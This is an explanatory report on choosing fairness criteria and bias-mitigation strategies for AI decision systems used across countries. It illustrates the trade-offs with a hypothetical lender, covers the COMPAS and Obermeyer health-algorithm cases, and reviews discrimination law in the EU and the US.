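# Designing bias mitigation for a global AI system: choosing between fairness criteria across populations

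## The design task and the measures it uses

Bias mitigation means finding and reducing the ways an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. These systems estimate something about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and someone then acts on the estimate. All such systems make errors, but bias is narrower than error. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" to mean a computer system's systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage certain people or groups in favour of others.

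To choose a mitigation strategy, designers decide whom to protect, which disparity to reduce, how to reduce it and what losses to accept in return. Engineers sort the methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change how the model learns from the data, and post-processing methods adjust the output of a finished model. *FairRF* (2026), a paper on automated search for fairer software, reports that a gain in fairness generally means less effective predictions. In experiments reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), this loss generally grew with the amount of bias in the data, and the correction with the smallest loss depended on the kind of bias. The experiments also showed that measurement bias (the records misstate the truth about a group) and historical bias (the records are correct, but describe the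 results of past unequal treatment) leave very similar traces in the data but call for different corrections. Designers therefore have to find out how the data came about, which they cannot work out from the statistics alone.

Deleting the group label from the data does not solve the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this "fairness through unawareness" because a model can infer the missing label from other features. Deletion can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto's *Fairness in Machine Learning* give an example from COMPAS, a program that many US probation departments use to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending.

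### Why use in many countries makes the task harder

Much of what a designer can take as fixed in one country varies across several, including which groups to compare. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, tells employers to keep hiring records by sex and by race or ethnic group. Its regulations list the racial and ethnic groups as Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white (EEOC, 2024). The list does not include caste, which a lender in India could hardly leave out.

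Base rates vary too. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here the share who would repay. It changes with unemployment, interest rates and the terms of the loan, so a company may build a model where 60% of applicants repay and use it where 30% do. Data quality varies with the reach of credit bureaus and public registers, and the quality of fairness tests varies too. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation* (2026) points out that the popular fairness benchmarks are mostly Western and miss many of the prejudices found in the Global South, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a model is fair in Lagos or Dhaka. Discrimination is also a legal concept, and Grazioso and colleagues note that its meaning depends on the legal system.

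International use also creates a choice between measuring the gap between groups over all countries together (the pooled disparity) and measuring it within each country (the within-country disparity). The two can differ. If most members of a group live in a country where the lender approves few people of any group, there will be a pooled disparity even if there is none within any country.

### From a score to a decision

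Most of these systems produce a score, the model's estimated probability of the outcome. A threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, the lender might approve everyone whose score is above 50%. With a higher threshold, the lender makes fewer bad loans but refuses more people who would have repaid.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the four possible kinds of case. A true positive is an applicant the lender approves who would repay, and a false positive is one it approves who would default. A false negative is an applicant the lender turns down who would have repaid, and a true negative is one it turns down who would have defaulted. "Positive" refers to the outcome the model looks for, whether or not that outcome is good.

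A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, and in group B, 300 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | A, would repay | A, would not | B, would repay | B, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 | 80 | 240 | 140 |
| Declined | 120 | 320 | 60 | 560 |
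| Total | 600 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

The lender approves 560 people in group A and 380 in group B. (A real lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. The example supposes that it does.)

### The fairness criteria

Each of the usual fairness criteria requires some rate, calculated from this table or from the underlying scores, to be the same in every group. In the formulas below, $G$ is the group, $S$ is the score, $D=1$ means the lender approves, and $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay.

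| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate, $P(D=1 \mid G)$ | 56% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate, $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | true positive rate, and false positive rate $P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Predictive parity | positive predictive value, $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G)$ | 85.7% | 63.2% |
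| Calibration within groups | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G)=s$ for every score $s$ | needs the scores | needs the scores |

So the same model passes equalised odds but fails both demographic parity and predictive parity. An applicant from group B can complain that the lender approves her group far less often. The lender can reply that it approves good risks at the same rate in both groups, and bad risks too. A shareholder might add that more than a third of the loans to group B will go bad, against a seventh of those to group A. All three are right about the figures. With base rates of 60% and 30%, no adjustment that still approves anyone can meet all three criteria, as a later proof shows. Even a model that predicted perfectly would approve group B less often, because a smaller share of its applicants are good risks.

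Demographic parity depends only on the decisions, not on who would repay, so it can be used where nobody can observe the true outcome or trust the record of it. Hardt and colleagues object that, because repayment is ignored, a lender could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in group A and lending at random in group B, provided the approval rates matched. They also object that it rules out the perfect model. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a wider gap than the flawed model produces. A milder version, conditional demographic parity, compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income. Someone has to decide which respects are legitimate, and a factor that stands in for group membership can hide the gap under study.

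Equalised odds requires that, among people who would repay, the chance of approval is the same in every group, and likewise among people who would not. Equal opportunity applies this requirement only to those who would repay. A perfect model always satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a reason to gather better data about everyone outside the majority, because a model that works well only for the majority fails the test. The argument depends on the recorded outcomes being right. If past lenders marked group B borrowers as defaulters more readily than others, a model can satisfy equalised odds against those records and still repeat the old unfairness.

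Predictive parity starts from the people the lender approved and compares the share who repay in each group. It reflects the decision-maker's view, since it concerns how reliably an approval predicts repayment.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to the score itself. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it to mean, for example, that 70% of the people in any group who receive a score of 70% turn out positive. Without calibration, a loan officer has a reason to treat two applicants with equal scores differently if they belong to different groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser version, in which a given score must correspond to the same probability in each group but need not equal that probability, so it suits tools that grade people from 1 to 10.

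Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. For example, a lender might approve 100 applicants from each of two groups, all with accurate repayment probabilities of either 90% or 60%. If 80 people in one group have the higher score and 20 the lower, 84 of the 100 will repay. If the other group has the proportions reversed, 66 will. Each score means the same thing in both groups, but the repayment rates differ because the groups have different mixtures of scores above the threshold.

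Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it combines both kinds of error. The lending model is right about 80% of the applicants in each group, but two groups could have the same accuracy even if one group's errors were mostly wrongful refusals and the other's were mostly bad loans.

In practice no gap is exactly zero. Grazioso and colleagues describe the common procedure of measuring the gap between two groups, or the largest gap between any pair when there are more than two, and comparing it with a tolerance chosen in advance. Choosing the tolerance is as much a value judgement as choosing the criterion.

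Two other criteria do not compare group rates. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, so someone has to define "similar". Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different but everything they chose for themselves had stayed the same. Applying it requires knowing what causes what.

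### The four-fifths calculation

The best-known tolerance comes from American employment practice. Under guidelines dating from 1978, the EEOC generally regarded a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse or disparate impact is a markedly worse result for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group, and EU law calls the related idea indirect discrimination. For the invented lender the calculation is

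$$\frac{380/1000}{560/1000} = 0.68,$$

which falls short of 0.8. The rule was written for hiring and promotion, so a lender can borrow it only as a rule of thumb, and the agency itself has now turned against it. The US Justice Department called the agency's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. On 8 December, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the agency voted 2-1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, the four-fifths rule among them, though employers can still be liable for disparate impact under federal law.

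The lender could reach the ratio of 0.8 in two ways. It could raise approvals in group B from 380 to 448, or it could cut approvals in group A from 560 to 475. The second option is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Both options produce the same ratio, so a designer who reports only the ratio will not see which one the correction produced.

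A ratio also doesn't show how many people a gap affects. Selection rates of 56% and 38% give a ratio of 0.68, and so do rates of 5.6% and 3.8%, but the first gap is 18 percentage points and the second is 1.8. Ratios are also unreliable when the numbers are small. Under the 1978 EEOC guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths might not count as adverse impact if it rested on few cases and was not statistically significant, while a smaller gap might count if it was significant and mattered in practice. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for 56% against 38%. With 50 in each, the same rates would mean 28 approvals against 19, and a conventional significance test would not rule out chance. A company that has just entered a small country will often have groups this small.

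### Selection as a benefit and as a burden

Because applicants want the loan, the error that hurts them most directly is a false negative. The lending model makes 120 false negatives in group A and 60 in group B. A false positive costs the lender money and can also leave the borrower with a debt she cannot repay.

Suppose a tax office has a model with the same table, but "would repay" becomes "has underpaid" and "approved" becomes "investigated". The harmful error is now the false positive, which puts an honest person under investigation, and the two groups' objections are reversed. Group A can object that the office investigates 56% of its members against 38% of group B. Group B can object that 37% of its investigations are of honest people, against 14% in group A. Equal opportunity, which in lending protected people who deserved a loan, now only ensures that the office catches the same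 share of underpayers in each group. The requirement that protects honest taxpayers is an equal false positive rate, which Grazioso and colleagues list as predictive equality.

In the University of Toronto notes, "equal opportunity" means equal false positive rates, while Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the term, used it to mean equal true positive rates. The two usages agree because Hardt and colleagues let 1 stand for the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, whereas in the COMPAS data 1 stands for reoffending. Anyone comparing two fairness audits should first check what 1 means in each.

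COMPAS is the best-known case of selection as a burden. The news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 of the defendants and confirmed both findings. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS has roughly equal predictive values and unequal error rates, the opposite of the invented lender's model.

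Even among risk scores for offenders, a high score can bring help. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal courts use to direct efforts at reducing risk. With this use, a false negative harms the person, who may miss out on that help. Which error matters depends on how the score is used, and a company that sells one model to clients in several countries may not control that use.

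### The order of the work

The decisions depend on one another, so their order matters. A designer must first define the groups, the harms and the predicted outcome for each country, because every rate in the tables above depends on them. The designer should next check the law, which can forbid a correction or even the collection of the group data needed for measurement. Measurement follows and provides the base rates, which determine how sharply the criteria conflict. Only then can the designer choose which criterion takes priority and decide whether one model and one threshold can serve every country. After that, the designer can correct the data, the training or the decision rule to meet the chosen criterion. Tests on live cases and monitoring come last, and a bad result can reopen any earlier decision.

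## Deciding which groups, harms and predicted outcomes matter in each country

If a lender leaves a group off its list, no later test will show how the model treats that group. The fairness criteria also won't show that the lender chose the wrong outcome to predict.

### Why US categories do not transfer

Most research on fairness has used Western data. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 416 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in AI. Of the 128 papers that used data about people from an identifiable country, 84% drew only on people in Western countries and 63% only on people in the United States. Part of the reason is that researchers reuse the same public datasets. For example, thirteen papers relied on the same set of records about 1,000 German borrowers. These figures show that few researchers had studied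 people outside the West, but not whether the methods fail there.

*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) cites this count and objects to a related habit in technical papers, which typically call the protected attribute $A$ and let it stand for race, gender or anything else. One benchmark took the stereotype "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and applied it to every group on its list, including Asians, about whom no such stereotype exists. Wang asks only that people justify carrying a method over from one kind of discrimination to another. Some measures, such as wage gaps, work for many groups, and adding a neglected group to an existing test may be the quickest way to get that group's problems noticed.

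American racial categories fit most of Africa poorly. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues report in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (2023) that most Africans identify by nationality and ethnicity rather than race, and that the continent has more than 3,000 ethnic groups. Comparing Black and white applicants in Nigeria would put nearly everyone in one group. Asiedu and colleagues propose comparing people by ethnicity, religion, language, skin tone and rural or urban home, among other attributes. They also warn that a model that works equally well for all races in the United States may not do so abroad, because disparities there may have different causes.

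Within Europe, the relevant group varies by country and sector. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing, French people of North African descent in the labour market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. The majority faith in one country is a minority faith in another, so listing "religion" without specifying which faiths is not enough.

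Much of this argument goes back to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. The paper lists groups by caste (a ranked social identity that people acquire at birth), gender, religion, disability, class, sexual orientation and ethnicity, along with proxies from which a model could infer membership in each group. The proxies for caste include surname, occupation, neighbourhood, skin tone and language.

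Proxies also transfer poorly between places. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. One interviewee pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village. Another said that members of the Hijra community, a marginalised intersex and transgender group, may share one home, so a model designed around family households may flag them as fraudulent. A lender that removes postcodes because they indicate race in Chicago may do little to reduce bias in India, where a surname can reveal both caste and religion.

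Later researchers have produced much longer lists. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give Indians, uses 87 identities, including 24 for caste and 30 for region. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests for language models, has 13 categories, including tribal community, linguistic group and occupations associated with caste. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) adds a category that no American list would suggest, the language in which a person went to school. It does so because access to English-medium schools varies with income, caste and family background. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that nobody has performance data broken down by caste for any system in use in India, and that collecting people's caste for an audit creates its own risk of misuse.

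### Drawing up the list

*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to the tests themselves. Testers often use the majority group's results as the benchmark, so any difference from the majority looks like a deficiency. Barcomb and colleagues want affected communities to help define fairness, not just label data, and to be able to refuse a system altogether. Their position paper doesn't test this method, and they accept that communities will disagree with one another. But consultation does reveal things that datasets miss, as the Hijra example shows.

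For the invented lender, the work in each country could go as follows.

1. Start with the groups that local law protects, which are a minimum.
2. Add groups that local research or history connects with disadvantage in credit. Recent migrants belong here, because a credit bureau in their new country may know nothing about the loans they repaid in the old one.
3. Ask local researchers and community organisations what is missing. *Nteasee* (2024), a study of AI for health in Africa, has interview questions that a lender could adapt, such as whether AI is likely to repeat stereotypes about particular ethnic groups, religions or countries.
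4. Write down how the model could infer membership of each group, and why the group is on the list or off it.
5. Check the size of each group locally before dropping any as too small.

The last step matters more for an international company than for a domestic one. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wang points out that American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the lender's applicants in one country, and that country supplies 5% of its applicants worldwide. The minority is then only 0.5% of the pooled data, so a 2% rule would let an auditor leave it out.

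### Mapping the harms

For each group, the designer then works out what happens when the model is wrong. The same error may be easy to reverse in one country and permanent in another. A first draft for the lender might look like this:

| | Wrongful refusal (omission) | Wrongful approval (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | An applicant who would have repaid | A borrower who defaults, any guarantors, and the lender |
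| How severe | A delay if other lenders exist, a lost business if they don't | Anything from late fees to the loss of land |
| How reversible | Reversible if the applicant can appeal or reapply in time | Often irreversible once the lender has seized property |
| What differs by country | Competition, working appeals, language | Bankruptcy law, collateral, collection practices |

These differences can change which group is worse off. In the example, the model wrongly refuses 120 people in group A and 60 in group B, and it wrongly approves 80 in group A and 140 in group B. Count a wrongful refusal as one unit of harm to the applicant and an unpayable loan as $w$ units of harm to the borrower. The totals are then

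$$\text{A: } 120 + 80w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 60 + 140w,$$

which are equal when $w = 1$. Where default is less harmful than a wrongful refusal, group A bears more harm. Where it is more harmful, group B does, although the model and its error rates haven't changed. Any value of $w$ is a judgement, and so is adding up harms to different people. But a lender that counts only wrongful refusals has already set $w$ to zero.

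The same prediction can do far more harm in one country than in another. Asiedu and colleagues note that 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality and that three punish it with death. A system that guesses people's sexual orientation to choose advertisements might cause embarrassment in one country and put someone's life in danger in another. In this case a correct guess is as dangerous as a wrong one, so an error table alone would not show the harm.

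Whether a harm can be reversed depends on whether people can get the decision changed. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to check that people can challenge the data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy, and to count the delay and paperwork that a system shifts onto applicants. Many of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees thought Indian users had no such remedy. Automation had removed the local officials who used to sort out problems, and people whose welfare payments stopped didn't know whom to ask. Only about 10% of Indians understand English, so an appeals page in English would be little help to most of them.

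An AI system may harm people who don't use it. Interviewees in the same study worried about apps that collect reports of unsafe places, because middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe. (Dalits are the people the caste system treats as lowest.) These reports could lead to heavier policing of residents who had never opened the app.

### Overlapping groups

A model can treat two groups equally, and men and women equally, and still treat the women in one group badly. Suppose that half the good risks in each of the lender's groups are women, and that the approvals fall like this:

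| Good risks approved | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 225 of 300 (75%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Group B | 135 of 150 (90%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Both groups | 360 of 450 (80%) | 360 of 450 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity between the groups and between the sexes, yet in group B it approves 90% of creditworthy men and only 70% of creditworthy women.

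The obvious response is to test every combination, but the number of combinations grows too fast. With $n$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^n$ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues work out a modest European case with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

$$2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592 \text{ groups},$$

and this leaves out age. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that with randomly drawn records, the number needed to test for the largest gap grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. The usual estimate is of the order of $|\mathcal{G}|/\epsilon^2$ records, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups and $\epsilon$ is the gap the tester wants to detect. For 2,592 groups and a gap of 5 percentage points that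 is about a million records, give or take a constant factor.

There are ways to reduce the number of records needed, but they can miss harm to small groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the single largest gap with an average over the worst-served groups, and then need records only in proportion to the square root of the number of groups. However, the average can hide one small, badly treated group. An older proposal multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that with a tolerance of 0.01, a model would pass for any group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it were wrong about every member. A company could also pass by collecting less data about the people its model serves worst. If a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group, the weighted gap is 0.14 when the group is 20% of the data, but 0.007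 when it is 1%.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum standard for every group rather than equality between groups. Someone still has to decide whether the burden of proof is on showing that the model meets the standard or that it falls short. If the standard is 70% accuracy and the model is correct for about 65% of a group of 50 people, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 76%. The model would therefore pass if the tester presumes it fair until proven otherwise, and fail if the tester presumes the opposite.

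Even unlimited data would not remove the difficulty, because each extra group adds a constraint on the model. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that a thousand or more constraints could make the solution poor or impossible to find. Equalised odds always has some solution, since a lender that approves everyone satisfies it for every group. The more likely problem is that a model treats all groups alike only because it no longer distinguishes borrowers who are likely to repay from those who are not.

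Wang thinks the large number of possible groups is a serious problem only in theory. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of intersectionality, made her point by comparing only Black and white men and women. On this view, the lender should test each listed group and add combinations where there is a local reason to, such as Dalit women or migrants with disabilities. This seems the only workable approach, but it will miss combinations nobody thought of, which is another reason to keep listening to complaints.

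### Choosing what to predict

The best evidence on choosing which outcome to predict comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year and used the prediction as a score for expected need. It didn't use race. Insurers record costs for everyone, and cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sicker patients generally cost more. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

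Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. However, the score was a nearly unbiased predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. Black patients were sicker at the same score because they cost \$1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, having had less access to care or received less of it.

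To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not involve retraining the model. When the researchers did train new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for one that predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the predicted outcome therefore nearly doubled the share, but left it well below the 46.5% reached in the simulation.

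Switching to the better target reduced accuracy only slightly. The patients ranked highest by the model of chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, but they had a larger share of the chronic conditions (14.8% compared with 10.5%). The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%.

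A simple model shows why better prediction would not have helped. Let $H$ be a patient's need, and suppose that yearly cost is $kH$ for white patients and $kH - d$ for Black patients, where $d$ is the care they miss. Two patients with the same predicted cost $c$ then have needs of

$$H_{\text{white}} = \frac{c}{k}, \qquad H_{\text{Black}} = \frac{c+d}{k}.$$

The Black patient is sicker by $d/k$ at every score, even if the model predicts cost perfectly.

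The usual fairness corrections would not have helped either. The score was already close to calibrated for cost. Equalised odds, with "high cost" as the outcome, would protect patients with high costs but not those who are ill and go untreated. Demographic parity would have made matters worse by reducing Black patients' share of those who qualified from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of the sample. A lower threshold for Black patients could produce any share the hospital wanted, but the program would still rank patients by cost within each group and favour those who were already getting care. The hospital would also need a measure of illness to know which share was right, and it could then train the model on that measure instead.

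Designers can look for this problem before launch by checking whether people with equal scores also match on a second measure that is closer to the real goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. They have to repeat the check in each country because the same record can mean different things in different places. Medical spending is probably an even worse guide to need where patients pay at the time of treatment and poor people go without care.

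Loan records have similar faults. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, some Indian lending apps treated the ability to repay within 30 days as a sign of good credit. A farmer who gets paid at harvest might repay in full but too late to pass that test. Their interviewees also described women who borrowed in the names of male relatives to avoid bias in credit scoring, and then repaid the loans. The lender's data would record these women as reliable male borrowers. A lender in such a country has to find out who repaid its loans before it compares true positive rates.

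## What the law requires and forbids in different jurisdictions

A lender faces three legal questions in every country: whether it is liable for a disparity it did not intend, whether it may collect data on ethnicity or religion to look for one, and whether it may treat groups differently to close the gap. The last question is the hardest, because laws that ban disparate impact usually also ban treating a person worse on the basis of a protected characteristic, and a correction for disparate impact can do that. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and Europeans call it direct discrimination.

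### Discrimination law in the European Union

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination whether or not it is intended. Directive 2006/54, which Luetz (2026) cites, bans it between the sexes at work. The directive defines it as a seemingly neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives apply the same test to ethnic origin at work, and to both sex and ethnic origin in services such as loans. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the EU-wide ban covers only work, so borrowers have to rely on national law for protection on those grounds.

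EU law sets no fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule. If the invented lender's groups were ethnic groups, approval rates of 56% and 38% would probably be enough for a regulator to presume indirect discrimination. The lender would then have to justify the gap. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether another model could have predicted repayment about as well with a smaller gap.

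Two regulators have applied this test to the algorithm that decides which Facebook users see a job advert. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs in several countries without targeting either sex. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men accounted for 90.9% of the views of adverts for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women for 78.6% of the views for jobs such as preschool teacher.

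In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that these results established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Facebook's owner, Meta, had failed to rebut. Meta accepted that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that the institute found a duty to monitor the algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise it. In October 2025 France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination. It gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and Meta replied that it disagreed and was assessing its options.

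*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports Meta's defence that its algorithm looks for the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. Meta was arguing, in effect, that base rates of interest differ. The French regulator ruled against Meta even though Global Witness had measured only who saw the adverts, which is the comparison behind demographic parity. A lender would have a stronger defence, because a default costs it money, while an uninterested viewer costs an advertiser almost nothing. Neither regulator is a court or can fine a company, so judges may still decide differently.

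EU law is much stricter about treating groups differently. The Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) warns employers that an algorithm may almost never select people directly on race, age or sex. Accurate statistics do not always justify such treatment. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds.

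An exception allows positive action to help a disadvantaged group. In hiring, the court has let employers prefer a woman to an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, provided they still assess each candidate individually. It has rejected automatic preferences. A group-specific threshold, meaning a lower cut-off score for one group, looks closer to these because it applies automatically. Yet in 2023 the Dutch institute ruled that a dating app was both allowed and required to change its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. A company can therefore be required to correct an algorithm without being allowed to use separate thresholds.

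### The AI Act and the draft standard on bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in credit, employment, education and welfare. These duties can apply to a lender based outside the EU. The scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers foreign providers, which develop systems, and foreign deployers, which use them, if the system's output is used in the EU. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

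These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay does not affect discrimination law, which was all the Dutch and French regulators needed.

The Omnibus also made it easier to collect sensitive data for testing. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so ordinary data rules apply to them. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament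 and Council, 2026) explains that bias can also come from deployers' actions and from tools outside the high-risk list, such as some that score applications for public permits.

The permission is already in force, so a lender can start testing before Article 10 requires it. Its conditions are strict, however. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the company must:

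- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from any other party;
- delete it once the bias is gone or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

These conditions rule out some ordinary auditing practices. A lender could not share applicants' ethnicity with an outside auditor, and perhaps not with a parent company abroad, although it could share anonymous totals for each group. Yearly monitoring is awkward because the lender must delete the data and may have to collect it again each time. The deletion requirement also makes group-specific thresholds very hard to use, because the lender needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the thresholds are in place.

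Article 10 does not name a fairness criterion. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that the Act leaves this to standards bodies, and that companies following an official standard can presume they comply. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the European Commission requested it to support the Act's rules on data. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scope includes bias from the algorithm's design as well as from the data.

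According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Providers must then choose and justify a metric for each risk and set their tolerances before testing. Otherwise, a lender that already knew its approval ratio was 0.68 could set the tolerance at 0.65 and pass. They record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every metric at once.

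The draft also puts the burden on the provider to prove that its system is acceptable, so a model would fail if one of the groups was too small for the test to be conclusive.

Critics think the draft leaves too much to companies. Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant cannot challenge the choice of metric. Most developers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, and the draft recommends testing real-world outcomes but does not require it. Davis and Schmidt doubt that a technical body has the legitimacy to decide what counts as fair. They also fear that a standard will be either too vague to help or too rigid to suit very different systems. Letting providers choose the metric avoids the rigidity but leaves the value judgement to companies rather than the people affected.

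### Disparate impact in the United States

American law on disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer had required a diploma and aptitude tests that disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the Supreme Court held that this could be unlawful without proof of intent. In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the main statute on job discrimination. If a hiring practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

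The statute stands, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to eliminate disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine, the EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would close every pending disparate-impact charge, and did so within the month. They also report that in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. LeadingAge reports that the health department followed on 24 July 2026, without inviting public comment.

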